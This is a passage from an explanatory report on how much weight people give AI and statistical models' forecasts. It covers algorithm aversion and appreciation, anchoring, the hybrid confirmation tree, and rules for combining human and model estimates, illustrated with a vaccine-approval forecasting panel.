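The formula also gives a single weight to use across many questions, and the best weight on a particular question can be quite different. The member who heard from the inspector has a smaller error than usual on this vaccine, and that error is less correlated with the model's, so that member should move less than 0.8 of the way, perhaps much less. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight, which was at least an adjustment in the right direction.

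### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The advisors in the classic experiments were mostly people. Research on whether algorithms get more or less weight than human advisors has produced two findings that seem to conflict.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast MBA students' performance from their application data. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. In the first of five studies, some of the 361 participants began with 15 practice rounds in which they saw how accurate the model's forecasts, their own, or both were. Others skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

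The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers who pick a slow route themselves think little of it, but they may stop trusting a GPS that picks one.

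Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse with a different design. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected aversion to the algorithm.

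Even a weight of 0.45 on the advice was too low. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so almost everyone would have done better to copy the advice. People can prefer algorithms to other advisors and still give them too little weight.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose between a model and a human forecaster, usually themselves, and they became averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes. Participants who had not seen it perform chose it more often than the human, which Logg and colleagues say later papers have often overlooked. Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no mistakes, could move partway towards the advice, and were comparing an algorithm with other people. The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It was also weaker among national security professionals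 who forecast regularly. They took less of the advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered as a result.

More recent work suggests that attitudes towards algorithms vary. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people divided about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

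Members of a forecasting panel are experienced, have their own views, and will see over a season how the model's forecasts turn out, all of which are associated with aversion to algorithms. Probabilistic forecasts make aversion more likely, because events to which a perfectly calibrated model assigns a 60% probability will fail to happen four times in ten. Members who count each of those as a mistake may abandon a model that is working properly.

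Letting people revise a model's estimates may make them more accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) reanalysed data from the first study, looking only at people who chose the model. Those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points did about as well as the unadjusted model, but those who could change ten of its forecasts freely made them worse. The option to revise made people more accurate mainly because more of them chose to use the model.

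### Is agreeing with an AI a bias?

Collins also objects to calling agreement with an AI "anchoring bias". Starting from a relevant number is usually sensible. For example, someone pricing a four-bedroom house might start with what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that an AI was 85% accurate when it was considerably worse, then treated their agreement with its wrong answers as a sign of bias. Collins argues that these participants were using the AI's answer as a prior, a reasonable starting belief given what they knew.

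Suppose that a participant's own yes-or-no judgments are right 60% of the time, the AI's are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, either the AI is right and the participant wrong (0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34) or the reverse (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09). The AI is therefore right in 0.34 / 0.43, or about 79%, of disagreements. A participant who believes the 85% figure should usually defer to the AI, although this will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, as can happen with any imperfect source.

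Collins thinks people usually stay too far from good advice, and cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which combinations of people and AI generally did worse than the better of the two alone. This finding gives only limited support, because a combination can do worse either when people ignore a good AI or when they follow a poor one. The objection to the label is stronger, because how far participants should have moved depends on what they had been told.

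People who agree with an AI may still be biased. A member of the vaccine panel might have good reason to move from 30% to 55% because of the model's record. But they might also have thought less about the inspector's story because they saw the 60% first, and their final answer would look the same either way.

### What the best weight leaves out

The derivation minimizes one person's error without accounting for what others do. If all 25 members give the model a weight of 0.8, four-fifths of the model's error enters every member's estimate.

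Rewarding people for their own accuracy doesn't help with this. Yaniv's students earned money for accurate answers, and a forecaster whose reputation depends on a personal Brier score has much the same incentive. Both do best by moving most of the way to a good model's estimate. But the ministry needs an accurate average, and a member can sometimes improve that average more by giving a less accurate answer that doesn't use the model's estimate.

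## The view that people and models should judge separately

On the third view, the ministry should hide the model's 60% estimate from the panel, collect the members' own estimates, and combine them with the model's by a rule it chose in advance. The model doesn't receive the members' estimates either. The rule sets how much weight the model's estimate gets, so no member has to decide how far to trust it.

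Keeping the members' forecasts separate from the model's lets a ministry decide how much weight to give the model by comparing it with the average of 25 people, which may be much more accurate than one person's forecast. Members who choose their own weights are each comparing the model with one person. If the weights are the same, separation doesn't change the result. When members average 40% and each moves halfway to the model's 60%, their new average is 50%, which is also what the ministry would get by taking the midpoint itself.

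In the earlier case, members are typically 20 points off, the model is typically 10 points off, and all the errors are independent. If all 25 members give the model a weight of 0.8, which is best for each of them individually, their average is typically 8 points off, compared with 4 points if they judge unaided. The ministry does best to average their unaided estimates and then give the model a weight of about 0.14, which brings the typical error down to 3.7 points. Judging separately helps less if the members make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the ministry's best weight on the model is about 0.5, and the typical error is about 7 points, compared with 8 if every member moves 0.8 of the way toward the model.

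Separate answers also leave a record. If the member who heard from the inspector writes 15%, the ministry can see the strong disagreement and ask why. Recording people's own estimates first keeps the same record while letting them revise. Once people have seen the model's number, pivoting is an option. It adjusts a crowd average to undo the double-counting of shared information.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

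Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a version of this view for yes-or-no decisions, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. It works as follows:

1. One person and the model each answer the question without access to the other's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person answers without seeing either of them, and the second person's answer is final.

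For example, a dermatologist may judge a mole harmless when the model has classified it as cancerous. A second dermatologist then examines the same image without knowing the model's classification and makes the final decision.

The outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and the model, but the second person only has to judge cases where the first person and the model disagree. The model is outvoted only when both people independently disagree with it, and at least one person always agrees with the final answer.

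Berger and colleagues calculate the tree's accuracy by adding up the three ways it can reach the right answer. If each person is right with probability p, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m

In the first term, the first person and the model are both right. In the second, the model is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the model and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, the tree is right 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6% of the time. That is better than the model alone or a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78% of the time. The first person and the model disagree in 38% of cases, so a decision takes 1.38 people on average.

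The tree can beat a better model because two people who agree are more reliable than one. Under these assumptions, two people who give the same answer are right about 84% of the time, so it makes sense to let them overrule a model that is right 80% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would do better alone. If people tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence, and even the 80% model may do better alone.

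### The tree against AI advice

Berger and colleagues tested the tree by simulation, using 10 datasets from earlier experiments in which people had judged the same cases with and without AI advice. In some experiments the same people judged under both conditions, and in others separate groups did. For each case, the researchers took every possible pair of unaided people, applied the three steps and averaged the results. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had seen the advice. The data covered 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had assessed skin lesions, and endoscopists had assessed colonoscopy videos. Lay people had judged deepfakes, news headlines and online reviews, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

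The tree was more accurate than advised people in all 10 datasets. Its advantage ranged from 0.2 percentage points, for judging whether beer reviews were positive, to 6.6 points, for spotting fake hotel reviews. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. The results for individual datasets are less certain, and four of their intervals included zero.

The gain came from the cases in which the first person and the model disagreed, about a third of the total.

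| When they disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised people ended up right | Tiebreakers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People advised by the model adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and contradicted their own. Independent tiebreakers agreed with the model's correct answer 71% of the time. Tiebreakers have no earlier answer to defend, and they only have to answer the original question, not judge whether the model is trustworthy.

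Advised people did much better when the model was wrong, but mostly because they seldom changed their minds. They accepted 34% of correct contrary advice and 20% of incorrect, so they were not very good at telling the two apart. Berger and colleagues separate this weakness from a general reluctance to take advice using signal detection theory, a standard method for distinguishing how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Both problems contributed to the tree's advantage. For the hotel reviews, where the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%, advised people could have matched or beaten the tree just by following the model more often.

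The tree therefore did better mainly because it made fuller use of the model. This result fits poorly with the first view, which predicts that people shown a model's answer will stay too close to it. It fits better with the advice-taking studies, in which people who have their own answer move too little toward the advice.

The table shows that, on average, tiebreakers were right in about 62% of disagreements and advised people were right in about 52%. But the model was also right in about 62% (21 of every 34), so an organization could have done about as well by always accepting the model's answer. Using a tiebreaker still ensures that a person agrees with every decision, which matters where the law requires human oversight, and it gives some protection if the model turns out to be worse than expected.

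The results combine datasets that differ in when people saw the advice. In the rearrest data, the deepfake data and one of the skin cancer datasets, people answered first and could revise after seeing the advice, and the tree's advantage was 4.6 to 5.8 points. In the four datasets on reviews and headlines, people saw the advice with the case, and the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points. That range is too wide to show whether the tree helps more in one order than the other. The original rearrest experiment also included a group that saw the risk prediction first, but Berger and colleagues left that group out.

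### What the tree costs

An organization needs a second person whenever the first person and the model disagree. They disagreed on 22% of book reviews, 49% of hotel reviews, and 20% of cases diagnosed by experienced endoscopists.

The more serious drawback is that when the models were wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and about 17 points less accurate than people without it. When the models were right, which was 77% of the time, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice, so it was more accurate on average. That average is less reassuring if a few of the models' mistakes would be disastrous.

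Private information can also get lost. Suppose the model predicts that the regulator will approve the vaccine, and the first panel member disagrees because of the inspector's story. The question then goes to a second member who hasn't heard the story and may well side with the model for the same public reasons. The tree records that the first member disagreed but not why. An organization could pass on the first member's evidence without their answer, but Berger and colleagues didn't test this, and the tiebreaker would no longer be fully independent.

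The choice of tiebreaker makes a large difference. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how accurate the first person was. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. Since the second person sees only a minority of cases, an organization can reserve its most accurate people for that role.

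Advised people rarely matched the tree's accuracy even when the model's reasoning was explained to them. Across four datasets, 16 versions of the experiment included explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all used the hotel reviews, where a tiebreaker was hardly better than a coin flip. The tree's largest shortfall, 6 points, was against people who saw the model's answer and a statement of the model's accuracy. When people are poor at a task and the model is good, telling them so may work better than consulting another person.

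### From yes or no to probabilities

The tree doesn't produce a probability. To use it, the vaccine panel would have to turn every estimate into a yes or no, perhaps with a cutoff at 50%. A member at 51% would then agree with a model at 99%, while a member at 49% would disagree with a model at 51%. The ministry would receive a prediction of approval without a probability, which would be little help in deciding how many doses to order.

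*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, applied the tree in this way to two forecasting datasets and four on other subjects. One of the forecasting datasets used 422 questions from ForecastBench and a language model's forecasts. Across the six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

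But the model alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, including one in which it was only slightly better than the average person. Berger and colleagues attribute this to people's answers being too alike. In five of the datasets, people agreed with one another more than with the model, even after allowing for how often they were right. When two people both contradicted the model, they were often making the same mistake.

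The cutoff gives an organization some control over which errors it risks. A low cutoff makes the model answer yes more often, so it takes two people to dismiss a case to which the model assigns even a modest probability. That could suit cancer screening, where missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. A funder that wants to avoid bad investments could set a high cutoff.

### When the model sees the human estimate

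The simplest way to combine human and machine probabilities is to average them. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared averaging with letting the model, rather than the person, revise after seeing the other's estimate. GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether George Weah would win re-election as president of Liberia. After each model had made a forecast, the researchers told it the human participants' median forecast and invited it to revise. Their prompt warned against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

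Seeing the human median improved GPT-4's average Brier score from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, which the paper reports as gains of 17% to 28%. But simply averaging the machine and human forecasts gave even better scores of 0.13 and 0.14. The models moved further when they started further from the median, so they were responding to the information, but the scores don't show whether they moved too little or too much.

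These differences of 0.01 are small, and Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned the comparison with averaging in advance. Their significance test also appears to count each model's three runs on a question separately, which treats 31 questions as 93. The result supports combining separate forecasts, but both models are now very old, and current models may be better at using a human estimate.

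*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a newer AI forecasting system, includes a test on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. The system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). The revised forecasts were therefore better than both the price and the system's unaided forecasts, but the test didn't include an average of the two.

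Models can also move towards human opinion without becoming more accurate, so their agreement with experts can be a misleading measure of accuracy. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), language models forecast companies' earnings per share from their official filings. Anchoring the forecasts on the consensus of professional analysts raised the share that fell within the analysts' own range from 41% to 60%, but it also moved the forecasts further from the earnings that companies later reported.

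### Choosing a rule

Averaging works well when the two sources are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Otherwise the choice of weights matters, and sometimes it is best to use only one source.

*AIA Forecaster* also combines its system's forecasts with market prices. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A blend that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. Blending is much less useful when the judgments aren't separate. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, a blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075. This version of the system had already seen the market price, so the blend probably counted the price twice.

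In a more recent test, the market did better alone. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) had language models forecast prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026. The market's final prices scored 0.176, and the models scored between 0.208 and 0.244 (lower is better). One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also shown the prices and moved about halfway towards them. Its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. Combining the models' forecasts with the market price by a formula didn't beat the market either, even with most of the weight on the price. Both methods did slightly worse than the market price because the models were less accurate and had little to add.

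The model can also be the stronger source. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which the human evaluators worked separately, as the third view recommends. No combination of a human evaluator and a model predicted outcomes better than the best model alone.

More flexible rules for combining forecasts may improve a mixed group's performance. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared groups of eight made up of people, models or both. With simple averaging, mixed groups performed between all-human and all-model groups. Mixed groups with selected members did better than groups of strong models, and the largest improvements came from rules that weighted members differently on different kinds of questions. Once a group had four members, adding more models to a simple average helped little because their forecasts were redundant, but adding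 people still brought useful variety.

Selecting members and setting weights both require a record of past performance. A ministry that forecasts dozens of similar approvals every year could build one. For a first-of-its-kind vaccine, the ministry would have to guess the weights, so a plain average is reasonable unless there is good evidence that one source is much better.

### Separate answers can share errors

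Hiding the model's estimate stops panel members from copying its mistakes, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both picked up from the same news stories. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine how much such shared errors matter to someone who knows their own accuracy but is unsure of the model's. If the model tends to be too low when the person is too high, giving it a little weight is sure to help on average, provided its estimates have some minimum connection to the truth. If they tend to err in the same direction, the benefit is guaranteed only when the person is fairly inaccurate and the model is reliably informative. Someone who knew exactly how good the model was could nearly always gain something from it.

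Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.22 for the results of 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 for ForecastBench questions. A correlation of 0.96 would leave almost nothing to gain from combining the forecasts, but that figure is hard to trust. The human forecasts in that comparison had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice what answering 50% every time would give. Comparing forecasts with yes-or-no outcomes also inflates the correlation, because an unexpected outcome pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. If a panel and a model both give a 60% chance of approval and the regulator refuses, both are 60 points too high, even if 60% was the best possible estimate.

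The 0.22 is more believable, and it is low enough that combining human and model forecasts is worth trying. Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's with prompts that asked, for instance, for contrarian reasoning or for factors others might have missed. Only one of the 12 pairings of prompt and task, the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, turned a positive correlation negative, and it made the model's own forecasts less accurate. Even so, combining those forecasts with the human ones reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

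## How far people move towards an AI estimate, and how much of that is bias

The anchoring and advice-taking views could both be right about the same panel. Its members might stay too close to a default they see before making their own estimate, and move too little towards one they see afterwards. Testing this means measuring how far people move under each procedure and working out how far they should have moved, which is much harder.

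### Measuring pull without a first estimate

A default-first procedure gives no individual weights, but experimenters can still measure the average pull by giving different people different defaults at random. Suppose half of a large panel sees 20% and answers 34% on average, while the other half sees 60% and answers 50%. If each answer is a weighted average of the default and what the member would otherwise have said, then

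answer = (1 − w) × unaided estimate + w × default

Random assignment makes the unaided estimates about equal, on average, in the two groups. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore removes them and leaves

pull = (50 − 34) / (60 − 20) = 0.4

This is Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index, with averages in place of medians. The equation also implies that members would have averaged about 43% without a default, which the experimenter can check with a third group that sees none. If that group averaged 34% instead, the low default would have had no effect and the high one would have moved people 16 of a possible 26 points, so a pull of 0.4 would describe neither group. As with an average weight on advice, the same pull can also come from a mix of people who copied the default and people who ignored it, although copying usually leaves a cluster of answers at exactly 20% or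 60%.

The method needs more people than most panels have. With 25 members whose answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around a pull of 0.4 would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. The method also requires showing some people a number the model didn't produce, unless the organizer can find two decent models that disagree by that much.

A pull of 0.4 doesn't by itself show bias. In the earlier example, the best weight on the model was 0.8, so 0.4 would be far too little. If the default were a random number, any pull would be too much.

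Labels can help separate anchoring from learning. The experimenter tells half of each group that the number came from a model with a good record, and the other half that a computer drew it at random. If the pull is 0.4 with the model label and 0.1 with the random label, then 0.1 is anchoring and the other 0.3 comes from the information people thought the number carried. This assumes that the two effects add together, and they may not. Anchoring tends to be weaker when people know that the anchor is random, so 0.1 could be too low. Some people will also doubt that the number is random.

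Even a clear result would not show whether people learned the right amount from the model, since they may trust it more or less than its accuracy justifies. To find out, researchers need a record of outcomes so they can calculate what weight on the advice would have given the smallest errors, as Yaniv did for historical dates.

### Weights on AI advice

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports an own-first experiment with 69 people, who took part as a university course assignment. They played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After each first forecast, they saw a recommendation labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, though the researchers had set all the numbers in advance. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to the city's AI and 0.55 to each of the other two sources.

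These weights are well above the 0.2 to 0.3 of older experiments, but they depend on the method of averaging. When the researchers averaged each person's weights and then averaged across people, the same rounds gave 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, and the city's AI went from first to last. The higher figures come from fitting a single weight to all the rounds at once, which gives more influence to rounds where the first forecast was far from the advice. Suppose someone moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 units away (a weight of 0.2), then 60 units towards advice that is 100 units away (0.6). The average weight is 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both rounds is almost 0.6.

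The difference suggests that people moved a larger share of the way when the advice was further from their own forecast. Three experiments in *Seeking advice*, which let people sample as many advisors' estimates as they liked, support this pattern. But Yaniv's more knowledgeable students moved a smaller share of the way when the advice was further from their own estimate. For a panel, the fitted weight is probably the more useful summary, because the members furthest from the model's estimate change the crowd average most when they move.

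Neither set of weights shows whether people prefer AI or human advice, because the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI, 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert) and each label appeared on different tasks in a fixed order. Giving the advice this much weight doesn't look like a harmful bias either, since the average error in this part of the experiment fell by about a third, from 69 units to 46, between people's first and final forecasts.

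People saw these recommendations automatically, but a model has less influence when they have to make an effort to see its estimate. In ten later rounds, participants could see the personal AI's number only by typing a code within eight or ten seconds. They obtained it in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and a quarter of those with a ten-character code, partly because many attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. If panel members have to open a separate program to consult a model, a small average shift towards its estimate could come from a few members who rely on it heavily and many who never look at it.

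*Stuck on Suggestions* comes closer to a default-first procedure. Its 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, waited two weeks, and then judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers still had the first estimates, but the experts had probably forgotten most of them. The weight on the AI was 0.44 overall. It was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when the AI was further away.

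Part of that split would appear even if nobody had looked at the AI's estimates, so it is not all evidence of good judgment about when to trust the AI. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers. Suppose the true figure is 50%, an expert first says 30% and the AI says 55%. On a second look without the AI, the expert might say 40%, which is nearer the truth and also 10 of the 25 points towards the AI's estimate. If the expert had first said 48% and the AI 70%, the second answer would probably be near 50%, hardly any closer to the AI's. Sorting cases by whether the expert or the AI was nearer the truth therefore attributes to the AI some changes the experts would have made anyway. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed people who judged the images twice without the AI.

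The weight of 0.30 on worse advice doesn't prove bias either. The experts didn't know which of the AI's estimates were worse than their own, and a less accurate estimate still deserves some weight if its errors are independent. With the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

The AI probably did cause some mistakes. The researchers looked at cases where an expert's second answer moved to the AI's side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. The expert moved to the wrong side in 38 cases and to the right side in 29, even though the average error fell.

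The countdown raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimates from 0.41 to 0.48. Insufficient adjustment would predict this, although Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure with ordinary anchors. Giving the AI more weight may also have been sensible, since the experts' unaided estimates were worse under the countdown while the AI's were the same.

### Agreeing with an AI that is wrong

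Researchers can also look for bias by showing people wrong AI answers and counting how often they agree. Collins disputes the "anchoring bias" label for experiments first reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). In one of these experiments, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw an AI's prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

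Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time helps people adjust away from an anchor. But nobody in their experiment worked without the AI, and people in a hurry make more mistakes anyway. With only two possible answers, every mistake on the eight students the AI got wrong counted as agreement with it. Coin flips would have rejected 50% of these false predictions. Collins adds that counting disagreements can't show whether people adjust from the AI's answer or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to.

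The second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without AI help. The AI was right about 60% of the time, and people could see three facts about each student that it lacked, such as weekly study hours. On students where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who worked alone for 25 seconds were right 62% of the time. People who had the same amount of time but saw the AI's prediction were right only 38% of the time. The extra time made little difference, since people who saw the prediction and had 18 seconds were right 36% of the time. When people with 25 seconds were also told that the AI had low confidence, they were right 44% of the time.

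A drop from 62% to 38% is strong evidence that people moved towards the AI's answers, but weaker evidence of bias. Participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and its correct predictions helped them about as much as its mistakes hurt. Their overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% with or without the AI.

The case for bias is clearest in tasks that people can do perfectly on their own, because advice can't improve their answers and the best weight on the AI is therefore zero, however accurate it has been. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 crowd-workers simple image-classification tasks across four studies, and substantial percentages followed wrong AI recommendations.

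Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of this to social pressure, which they measured as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. People followed the AI less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects. That is mildly encouraging for a panel on vaccines, but forecasters can't check their answers by looking at a picture. A member who goes along with the model out of discomfort may believe its estimate persuaded them.

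### When several AIs agree

A member who consults several models may also respond to how much the models agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people and three yes-or-no tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. People answered, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answers. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the AIs' majority answer switched to it.

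| AIs for and against the majority answer | Majority's lead | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

If the AIs' errors were independent, only the majority's lead should matter. An AI that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and an equally accurate AI that disagrees cancels this out. A single AI, a 2–1 split and a 3–2 split would be equally good evidence, and a 3–0 split would be as good as a 4–1 split. Yet in all three tasks, people switched less often when more AIs dissented from a majority with the same lead. They may have given dissent too much weight, or they may have realized that AIs tend to disagree on hard cases, where even the majority is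 less reliable. Each panel size had only about 30 people per task, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

When three AIs all gave the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one usually abandoned it. They kept it 21% of the time for income, 42% for reoffending and 32% for dating. When the AIs split and the majority was wrong, people kept the right answer 60% to 75% of the time.

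Following a unanimous panel of AIs was still reasonable in most cases. If three AIs with independent errors gave the same answer, they would be right about 93% of the time. These AIs were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than that, but participants had little way of telling how much weaker. Human panel members who see three language models agree on 60% face the same difficulty.

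Social pressure seems to have mattered less here than in Liel and Zalmanson's studies. People who reported feeling more pressure from the AIs switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not measurably change how often people switched. Consulting three AIs instead of one made people more accurate on the income task (74% against 71%) and the dating task, but five AIs were no better than three.

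### Seeing the number first or second

In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists agreed with the AI more when they saw its likelihoods first. Seeing advice first can also push people away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies in which some people saw advice before forming an opinion, while others formed an opinion first and could revise it after seeing the advice. When the advice was typical of what people would have said anyway, those who saw it first gave fewer answers close to it.

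The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes an experiment in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could earn a bonus for coming within three years. The advice they received was the median guess of a separate group, though they heard only that it came from another survey taker. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and they tended to adjust from it to a slightly higher or lower age.

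Rader and colleagues call this a "push-away" effect and attribute it to how confident people are in the advice. People who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to search for further cues. For example, someone who has already guessed an age of 42 and then sees 41 will probably take the near match as confirmation and stay close, whereas someone who sees 41 first may look at the photograph, notice some grey hair and settle on 44.

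Extreme advice had a different effect in an experiment with 1,232 people, some of whom saw age estimates that were much too low or too high, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw this advice before guessing stayed too close to it, which made them less accurate. Those who guessed first were less influenced by bad advice and more accurate overall, although both groups did better than people who received no advice.

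Adjustment from a starting number can explain both results. People who start from an extreme number mostly adjust in the right direction but stop too soon. People who start from a typical number are already near the answer they would have given, so any adjustment takes them away from it. Rader and colleagues found that people also moved away from the anchor in classic anchoring tasks when it was the median answer.

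Researchers who randomize defaults can miss this effect if they look only at averages. If the default is 40% and half the panel moves to 35% and half to 45%, the average is still 40%. To detect the effect, researchers need to know how many answers fall close to 40% when people see no default, when they see the default first, and when they see it second.

An organizer can also create a default-first procedure by accident. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people who put a number in their request for advice gained less from averaging the replies, because the number introduced shared error. A chair who asks members whether 60% sounds right has shown them a default, even if they then fill in a blank form.

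Showing members the default first should produce more convergence than asking for their own estimates first when the default is far from what they would have said, when they know little about the question, or when accepting the default saves work, as on a prefilled form. The same should hold when people who answer first, like Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, seldom reconsider. Showing the default first should produce less convergence when the default is near the middle of members' own views, they have time to look for further evidence, and people who answer first are willing to revise.

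A good model's estimate will often be near the middle of a panel's views, because the members and the model draw on much of the same news. Members might push their own estimates away from it, though probably less than Rader and colleagues' participants did, since a model with a known record should inspire more confidence than an anonymous survey taker. A badly wrong default is the greater danger, because seeing it first would keep members closest to the model when they most need to depart from it. The organizer can't tell in advance which questions will have this problem.

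## Whether people's own information survives the revision

An average pull of 0.4 towards the model's estimate doesn't show whether the inspector's story still influences the member who heard it. Suppose this member would have said 20% without the model. After seeing the 60%, they might say 36%. The story has less influence on that answer but still lowers it, and a ministry that knows roughly how far people move towards defaults can tell that this member disagreed strongly.

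Alternatively, the member might remember the story, decide that it isn't reason enough to change a good model's estimate, and submit 60%. Or the member might find 60% reasonable and never think about the factory. The ministry receives the same number either way, but an organizer who wants to recover the story would only have to ask for it in the first case, and would have to remind the member of the factory in the second.

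An experimenter can measure how much of a fact survives by giving it to a random half of the participants and showing a default to a random half of each group. Then

surviving share = effect of the fact on answers with the default / effect of the fact without it

If the story lowers the average answer by 20 points among people who see no default and by 12 points among people who see one, 60% of its effect has survived. Like an average pull, this share would be the same whether 40% of people copied the default and the rest ignored it, or everyone moved 40% of the way toward it. In the first case the story has no effect on 40% of the answers, while in the second it still affects all of them.

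Heavy shrinking toward the AI's probability can also lose people's own information, because rounding can erase the small differences that remain. If members move nine-tenths of the way to an AI's 60%, someone who would have said 10% arrives at 55% and someone who would have said 30% arrives at 57%. If both round to the nearest five, both write 55%.

### Unique human knowledge

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known argument that people lose what they know. It uses an analytical model, image classification experiments and a simulation to study "unique human knowledge", meaning what humans know that an AI does not. With advice from an AI, people's answers became individually more accurate but more alike, and their unique knowledge decreased.

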